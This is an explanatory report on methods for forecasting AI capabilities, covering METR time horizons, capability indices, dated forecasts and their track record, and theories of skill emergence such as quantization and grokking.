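Yu and colleagues compared ten base models with the post-trained versions that their developers had released. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95. The base models' scores on HumanEval had a correlation of −0.39 with those SWE-bench scores, so skill at writing short programs did not predict which of these models would make good agents.

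With ten models of very different strength, however, a high correlation isn't hard to get. APTBench, an older test for base models, reached 0.88 with its software questions, even though Yu and colleagues judged 43% of them invalid. Differences in post-training could also have affected the ranking, so Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models the same post-training. The three ranked in the expected order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

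These measurements rank base models but don't predict the scores they will reach. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a way to predict scores within a single training run. Its developers saved a copy of the model every 50,000 steps and gave each copy the same post-training. A formula fitted to copies from the first 500,000 steps, using only measurements from before post-training, predicted later copies' scores on a tool-use test fairly well.

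A model's improvement is harder to predict than its final score, and for a skill that starts near zero, nearly all of the final score is improvement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally have a higher pass@k after it, but this partly reflects ability they already had. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) separates existing ability from improvement on individual problems, using two base models. Signals available before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the variation in improvement.

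Safety testers also start agents partway through tasks, often at a series of milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent fails ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, it could still have a success rate of about 9% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can conclude that its chance of finishing the task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they can conclude this for only up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points. Even when an agent fails every test, testers can therefore draw only a limited conclusion about the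 current model and none about the next one.

### The skill has to be named in advance

All these methods start from a task that someone has chosen, and most also need other inputs. PassUntil needs a way to check huge numbers of answers automatically, Snell and colleagues' method needs examples for fine-tuning, and methods that use hints need worked solutions or a stronger teacher. Yu and colleagues' method needs an agent that has already completed the task. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the Stanford researchers had frontier models write the solutions, so they were forecasting when smaller models would be able to do what frontier models already could. A developer at the frontier would often have to pay people to write solutions, and for an unsolved problem there may be no solution available.

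Exploit writing would have been a good skill to forecast. Anthropic already suspected that it was coming, exploits for patched flaws are often public, and a program can check whether an attack has worked. Anthropic would still have needed a series of smaller models trained in a similar way, and a way of giving hints that works over long agent runs. Nobody could have used hints to forecast box riding in hide-and-seek, because the researchers hadn't thought of it and had no example to show the agents.

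Looking inside the network doesn't remove this limit. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and predicted when each would learn to continue repeated text. Induction heads perform this skill and depend on heads that attend to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of a previous-token head as an early sign. The runs formed this head in almost the same order as they learned the skill (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

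Howe then designed an artificial language in which previous-token heads were useful for something else. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction heads could not form. Also requiring early signs of copying eliminated these false alarms. A forecaster using this method therefore needs to know the skill, the parts it is built from, and what else those parts might do. To forecast exploit writing this way, researchers would first need a similar account of how a network does it.

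Developers can use models to find more skills to test for. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which one model proposes open-ended tasks and tests another model on them. The system found thousands of abilities in GPT, Claude and Llama models, along with surprising failures. It reveals skills only in models that already exist, but a developer could give small models the same tasks with hints and look for tasks on which they are starting to improve. That would catch some skills nobody had thought to test, as long as the first model proposed a suitable task and someone could supply a solution to base the hints on.

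## Extrapolating capability over time

Forecasters can plot the ability of the best models against their release dates and extend the line. They can do this even if they have no small models to test and don't know how much compute went into a large one. The release date stands in for everything that tends to improve over time, including compute, algorithms and post-training. Forecasters don't have to predict each of these separately, but the forecast will fail if the combined pace of improvement changes.

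Ordinary benchmark scores are poor for extrapolating trends because they can't go above 100%. Forecasters therefore mostly use two kinds of measure that have no fixed maximum: METR's time horizon and capability indices.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed or, for some tasks, uses an expert's estimate. A program can check the answers.

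An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = σ(s · log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. With these figures, s is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. For a task of about nine hours, four times the 50% horizon, the formula gives GPT-5 a 24% chance of success.

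An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't imply an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

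The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks because the curve has only two adjustable constants, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR (2026) points out that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth:

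horizon after m months = H₀ · 2^(m/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. An exponential curve fitted those models' horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

### How a capability index works

A capability index combines different models' scores on many benchmarks. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores under the standard S-shaped formula for capability.

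If a model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores can be used to put both on the same scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 95% on the same test and 20% on a harder one, and model C scores 70% on the harder one. If the curves have a slope of 1, a model's ability minus a test's difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success. B is then 2.94 units above A, the harder test is 1.39 above B, and C is 0.85 above the harder test. C is therefore 5.18 units above A, even though A and C were never given the same test.

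The link is weak when a score is close to 100%. If B had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, C's lead over A would have been 5.71. An index also has no natural unit. To express it in hours, a forecaster has to fit a line relating index scores to time horizons on models that have both, then apply it to models that have only an index score.

### How much the doubling time matters

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, the longest METR had published by the end of that year. A forecast of the best model's horizon a year later would have depended heavily on the assumed doubling time.

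| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, models since 2019 | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 131 days | Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 10 times | 50 hours |
| 89 days | Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 17 times | 86 hours |

The 131-day and 89-day figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The 3.6-month figure became available only at the end of the year, so nobody could have used it for this forecast.

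*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growth from 5 to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling time of about five months. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, and a horizon always depends on the tasks used to measure it. A model that is good at short, tidy programming jobs may have a much shorter horizon on a set with more open-ended work, even if the tasks in both sets take people equally long.

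METR's previous revision was much smaller but still changed individual results a lot. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the set to 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

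A doubling time measured on a single set of tasks is easier to interpret. If harder tasks halve every model's horizon, the doubling time stays the same. Lower horizons on the new tasks would reconcile the two figures in the November update. If horizons on those tasks doubled every 3.6 months throughout the year, a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 implies that the leading model a year earlier had a horizon of a little under three hours, compared with five hours on the older tasks.

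### Apollo Research's forecasts

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published dated forecasts for three agent benchmarks. The work came from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme. They first predicted a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and then predicted its benchmark score from the rating:

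Elo = c · date + d
score = σ(e · Elo + f)

They fitted the line to only the best models at each date, because they wanted to forecast the frontier, and fitted the S-curve to all their models. In a test on 38 older models and six question-answering benchmarks, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points using Elo, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a general score from principal component analysis gave a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for nearly every leading model. Some of these tests covered only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for the following year.

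Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The table shows the forecasts for strong elicitation.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% (95% interval) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | About 81% in January, 94% in April |
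| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Every challenge attempted solved by April |

The SWE-bench results are Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (January) and Mythos Preview (April). The January forecast was about six points too high, but the forecast date for reaching 90% was off by only about a month. Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench came eight months before the central forecast date, at the very start of the forecast interval. Mythos Preview was not public, so a forecast about public models would have come true somewhat later.

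Both forecasts relied on the same predicted Elo ratings, so an error in those ratings would have made both too early or both too late. The difference must come mainly from the link between Elo and each benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues noted that few people had tried hard to get good scores on Cybench, which left more room for improvement there than on the popular SWE-bench. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts didn't account for reasoning models, which use much more compute at run time. Elo ratings measure which answers people like, so they may rise little when a model gets much better at breaking into a server.

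The third forecast was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval may fairly reflect the forecasters' uncertainty, but it is so wide that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because recent growth might have been faster.

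METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to Cotra's first forecast and far below the second. The comparison with the second is a little unfair, because that forecast was about tasks like those in METR's existing set, and Cotra doubted that METR would be able to build enough of them to measure such long horizons. The best public models in November may well have had a horizon much longer than 27 hours on tasks of that kind.

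Even so, the revision relied heavily on one uncertain measurement. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was consistent with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold jump. Cotra recognised this and gave more weight to other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, however, and Cotra thought agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on such work.

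Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. Under those arguments, horizons might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but without the very large jump those arguments allowed for. The scenario *AI 2027* required a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month, and a commenter on tdo's page put the actual figure at 75%.

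Over a longer period, forecasts were mostly too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

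Benchmark percentages exaggerate some errors of this kind. Scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve, so a forecaster who is wrong by some months about general ability can be wrong by tens of points about a score. But 32% and 94% are 3.5 units apart on the logarithmic scale of a capability index, which is still a large error. A tally like Todd's also contains fewer independent tests than forecasts, because if AI in general improves faster than people expect, most of their forecasts will be too low.

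### Errors in the human timings

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could change much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the timings were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another.

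An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about eight months if they double every seven.

Some of the errors have a known direction. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that many people fail looks quicker than it is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, so METR thinks its timings are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job.

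The slope would change if the timing errors grew with task length. ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to check whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it had, the timings for long tasks are too short relative to those for other tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's trend indicates.

### Choosing a curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

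The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, as the longest horizon rose from under 4 minutes (GPT-4) to about an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore come from the tasks more than from improvements in the models. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because later models were already past it.

The shape of the trend over time is even harder to determine. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

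A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months on one curve. On a second curve, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon has grown 8 times on the first curve and about 11 times on the second, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After three years, it has grown about 500 times on the first and nearly 4 million times on the second, and four months later the second curve would reach infinity. A forecaster could not tell from the first year's data which curve to use.

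### Running out of long tasks

A set of tasks can measure a horizon well only if it contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this limit, horizon estimates depend more on technical choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve-fitting method, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR also found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and that a different mix of tasks could halve or double them.

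METR's new tasks raise the limit, but each further extension takes more work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

Cotra suspects that the concept of a time horizon may break down for tasks that take weeks. Several people can usually work on parts of a month-long software project at once, whereas one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish because each step depends on the last. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that each take a week or two, an agent with a horizon of 80 hours could make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon might rise sharply. METR already excludes the simplest cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But Cotra expects that dividing a six-month project cleanly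 enough for agents might itself be a two-month task, so very long horizons would still require skills that shorter tasks don't test.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a large project and other people's opinions of the result. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check.

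The trend seems to extend beyond METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other kinds of work, including science questions, computer use and self-driving. Results on individual benchmarks were noisy, but together they suggested similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. Most of these benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so they provide less evidence about work that needs judgement.

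The November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of them useful, though models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Such ratings show that models are improving but not how fast, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

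In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on time horizons are badly wrong about real work. Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. For the same models, 80% horizons estimated from a capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

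Some of this gap comes from the choice of 80%. Employees sometimes give an AI a task it can't complete because the request is unclear or requires access it doesn't have. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible regardless of their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, this divides the 80% horizon by about 5.5 but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

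Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but if they made up 15% of the tasks, a gap of about sixfold would remain. Some of that may come from how the horizons Naam criticises were estimated, since they were converted from an index. The remainder is plausibly a real difference between tidy and messy work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

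Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the index-based trend predicted. A fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon without slowing growth, so it can't explain the slower growth. But the evidence covers four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since employees tend to give harder work to better models. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and its models may be further ahead. A longer series of 50% horizons, measured on a fixed sample of real tasks, would test Naam's argument much better.

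### Smooth averages and surprises in single skills

Like loss, an average over many skills can follow a steady trend while individual skills stray far from it. Suppose a forecaster tracks 16 skills, and each is ahead of or behind the general trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of six months. If the skills vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 1.5 months, but there is about a 31% chance that at least one skill is a year or more ahead. People will notice that skill and call it a surprise, even though the average is not unusual.

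Real skills don't vary independently, and some of the differences between them are systematic. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mostly on metrics of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Answers are also easy to check in Cybench and FrontierMath, where the forecasts were far too low, and in exploit writing, where Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend. A forecaster could reasonably have allowed for faster progress on skills like these than in AI as a whole.

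But extrapolation helps only with skills the forecaster is already tracking. Someone who had perfectly predicted METR's time horizon for September 2026 would still have had no particular reason to expect that GPT-6 Astra could paint a picture with a robot arm.

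## Predicting skills from theory

Predicting a skill by extending a trend requires earlier scores. A theory of how networks learn could in principle predict skills without them, by deriving from the training data which skills a network will acquire and in what order. Several theories attempt part of this, but their most accurate predictions so far are about artificial tasks.

### Skills learned in order of use

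Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or the rule for continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful ones first, so a larger network simply gets further down the same list. They also assume that the share of predictions that rely on the kth quantum falls as a power law:

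p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and dividing by ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the text where it helps. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the extra loss b − a on all the text that relies on later ones, so

L_n − a = (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ constant · n^(−α)

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. The total loss therefore follows a smooth scaling law even though each quantum is learned all at once.

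If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's parameter count N, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the kth quantum, so the last quantum the network learns is the nth, where D·p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

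The following table uses invented values, α = 0.5 and τ = 1,000.

| Rank of the skill | Share of examples that use it | Examples needed to learn it | Removable loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 83,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.038% | 2.6 million | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 83 million | 2.4% |

A model trained on 2 million examples would lack the hundredth skill, and one trained on 3 million would have it. But learning that skill removes only 0.038% of the original removable loss, so nobody would notice the drop on a graph of the loss.

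Michaud and colleagues point out that this suggests a way to forecast when a model will learn a skill. If developers could estimate how often the skill would help to predict the training text, they could use the theory to calculate how much text the model would need to learn it. A skill ten times as rare as one the model has already learned would need ten times as much text.

The researchers first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input combines a code identifying the task with a string of 100 bits, and the answer is whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Each task uses a different set of three bits, and the researchers set the task frequencies to follow a power law. As they gave small networks more neurons or more data, the average loss fell smoothly, while the networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent.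 This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers built the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

Their evidence from language models is much weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, loss fell with the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, after they left out the largest of the seven models because it didn't fit. The frequencies of the quanta should then fall with an exponent of 1.083. To estimate those frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those on which training would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing sequences of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which the researchers considered uncertain by 0.2 or more.

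That result is consistent with the theory, but too imprecise to use in a forecast. Ten times the parameters would remove 17% of the removable loss if the exponent were 1.083, but 42% if it were 1.24. The method also covered only tokens that the smallest model could already predict, so it could not have detected a skill that only larger models have.

Most individual tokens did not behave like single quanta either. The loss dropped at one model size on a few tokens, but it improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, and concede that it might be simpler to assume learning is smooth. Some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance differences between training runs, since the researchers had only one run at each size.

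Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but changes the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of more parameters well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, loss falls equally fast with parameters and training steps, which fits published scaling laws better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a single scaling law for parameters and data, on the grounds that a shortage of either limits how many skills a model can learn.

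Frequency may also be a poor guide to the order in which models learn skills that depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model could therefore learn a common skill late because one of that skill's components is rare.

### A version with an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills arrive abruptly. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of artificial tasks and derived this abruptness from how training works.

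Their simplified network has every skill built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength R is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. Training changes each number in proportion to the other, so the strength grows faster as it gets larger. If the two numbers start out equal, then

dR/dt = 2ηp·R·(S − R)

where η is the learning rate, p is how often the skill comes up, and S is the strength at which the network performs the task perfectly. The solution is an S-curve:

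R(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1)·e^(−2ηpSt))

R₀ is the skill's strength at the start of training. If R₀ is a ten-thousandth of S, the skill takes about 60% as long to reach 10% strength as it does to reach 90%. Training time t appears in the formula only multiplied by p, so a skill that comes up half as often follows the same curve at half the speed.

An ordinary network also has to discover each skill, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant in their formula, which they fitted to a network learning a single task. The constant slowed the predicted learning 22-fold. They then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks, the most common of which came up about 13 times as often as the rarest. The predictions closely matched the actual learning curves. Similar calculations worked for the amount of data and the width of the network, and the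 timing predictions also worked for a transformer.

Developers would want this kind of forecast because it predicts later skills from the first one. It works because all the tasks are equally hard, learning one doesn't help with another, and the researchers know exactly how often each comes up. None of these conditions holds for the skills in a language model.

### Combinations of skills

Most useful tasks need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) analyses how quickly a model improves at combinations of skills. The paper assumes that each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text. For example, if a text says that councillors refused protesters a permit because "they" feared violence, a question could ask who "they" were.

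Arora and Goyal take the scaling law for loss as given instead of modeling training. They assume that a model's mistakes on the questions closely track its excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss. Based on published figures, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text roughly halves the excess loss. From these assumptions they prove that a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills.

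A rough calculation shows why. If a model misunderstands 10% of texts, at most 20% of pairs of texts include one it misunderstands. A pair draws on about twice as many skills as a single text. If scaling up halves the model's error rate to 5%, the rate for pairs falls to at most 10%. The larger model therefore handles twice as many skills at least as well as the smaller model handled the original number.

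The result is relevant to unintended capabilities because training text can't include every combination of skills. Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion sets of four. If a model can handle even a tenth of these combinations, it must handle many that were not in its training text. The general models of 2026 are consistent with this, since most of their surprising abilities combined skills that developers had trained.

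However, the proof assumes that the skills in each text are a random sample. In real text, some skills nearly always occur together and others almost never do. A model could therefore have a low average error and still fail at the unusual combinations that would surprise people.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested unusual combinations of skills in *Skill-Mix*. They chose language skills at random, such as metaphor and red herring, and asked models to use them all in a short text on a random topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and they argued that it probably hadn't seen most of those combinations in training. The experiment supports the claim that models can combine skills in new ways, but doesn't test whether the theory can predict when a particular combination will appear.

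A related theory predicts more abrupt changes. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network with random links between them, and supposes that a model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them. If each skill has fewer than one link on average, only small clusters form. Above one link, a single large cluster appears, and its share γ of all the skills satisfies

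γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

where c is the average number of links per skill. The share is zero at c = 1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. For a task that needs five random skills, the chance that all five are in the large cluster is about 7% at c = 1.5, 32% at c = 2 and 74% at c = 3. A test that mixes tasks of different difficulty would improve more smoothly, because its score averages many such curves. To turn this into a forecast, someone would have to measure the links between real skills in a real model, including skills the model doesn't yet have.

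### Grokking and measures of hidden progress

A network sometimes memorises its training examples early on but becomes able to solve new ones only after much more training on the same examples. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network.

Researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network was trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised them within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its performance on the remaining pairs didn't improve sharply until around 10,000 passes.

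The finished network turned each number into an angle and added angles with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. It did this for a few values of w and added up the scores.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure its growth. They took copies of the network saved earlier in training and removed everything from the output except the parts that used those values of w. The loss calculated from the remaining output fell steadily for thousands of passes before test accuracy jumped. In a separate test, they removed only those parts and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss rose over the same period, which showed that the network was relying less on memorised answers.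 The jump came near the end, when weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks parameters, removed the memorised answers.

Someone watching these two measures would have had plenty of warning. But Nanda and colleagues could construct them only after analyzing a network that already had the skill, so no one could have used them to predict the skill the first time it appeared.

Tian (2025) comes closer to an actual prediction in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, which divides learning in two-layer networks into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden layer's initial random features. Weight decay then lets useful information about the answers reach the hidden layer, where each neuron begins to learn a feature independently. Finally, the neurons interact, and training shifts towards features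 that are still missing.

During the independent stage, each neuron climbs towards a peak of a mathematical function that depends on the task, and the peaks are the features that the network can learn. For tasks such as clock addition, one can work out these features in advance. Tian also proves that with M numbers, which form M² possible pairs, a number of examples proportional to M·log M is enough to preserve the peaks that lead to a general solution. The theory therefore predicts what the network will learn and how much data it needs, but only if the forecaster already knows the mathematical structure of the task, and nobody has a comparable description of programming.

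The training that produces grokking in the strict sense also differs from that of large models, which are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studies networks trained on each example only once, so they can't memorise the examples first. The networks did badly on both training and test examples at first, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Before that, they had gradually learned internal features that made little visible difference to their performance, which shows that hidden progress doesn't require memorisation.

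Berti and colleagues list methods for monitoring grokking while larger language models are pretrained. These methods measure how consistently a model sends similar inputs through the same internal parts. They may show that a model is starting to generalise, but not which skill it will gain. The measures for clock addition track that skill before it shows up in test scores, but no developer appears to have published a similar measure for a complex skill in a frontier model.

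### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, how often a skill appears depends on the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own practice material, so whatever earns more reward becomes more common in later training. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, describes the framework as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several training set-ups and models.

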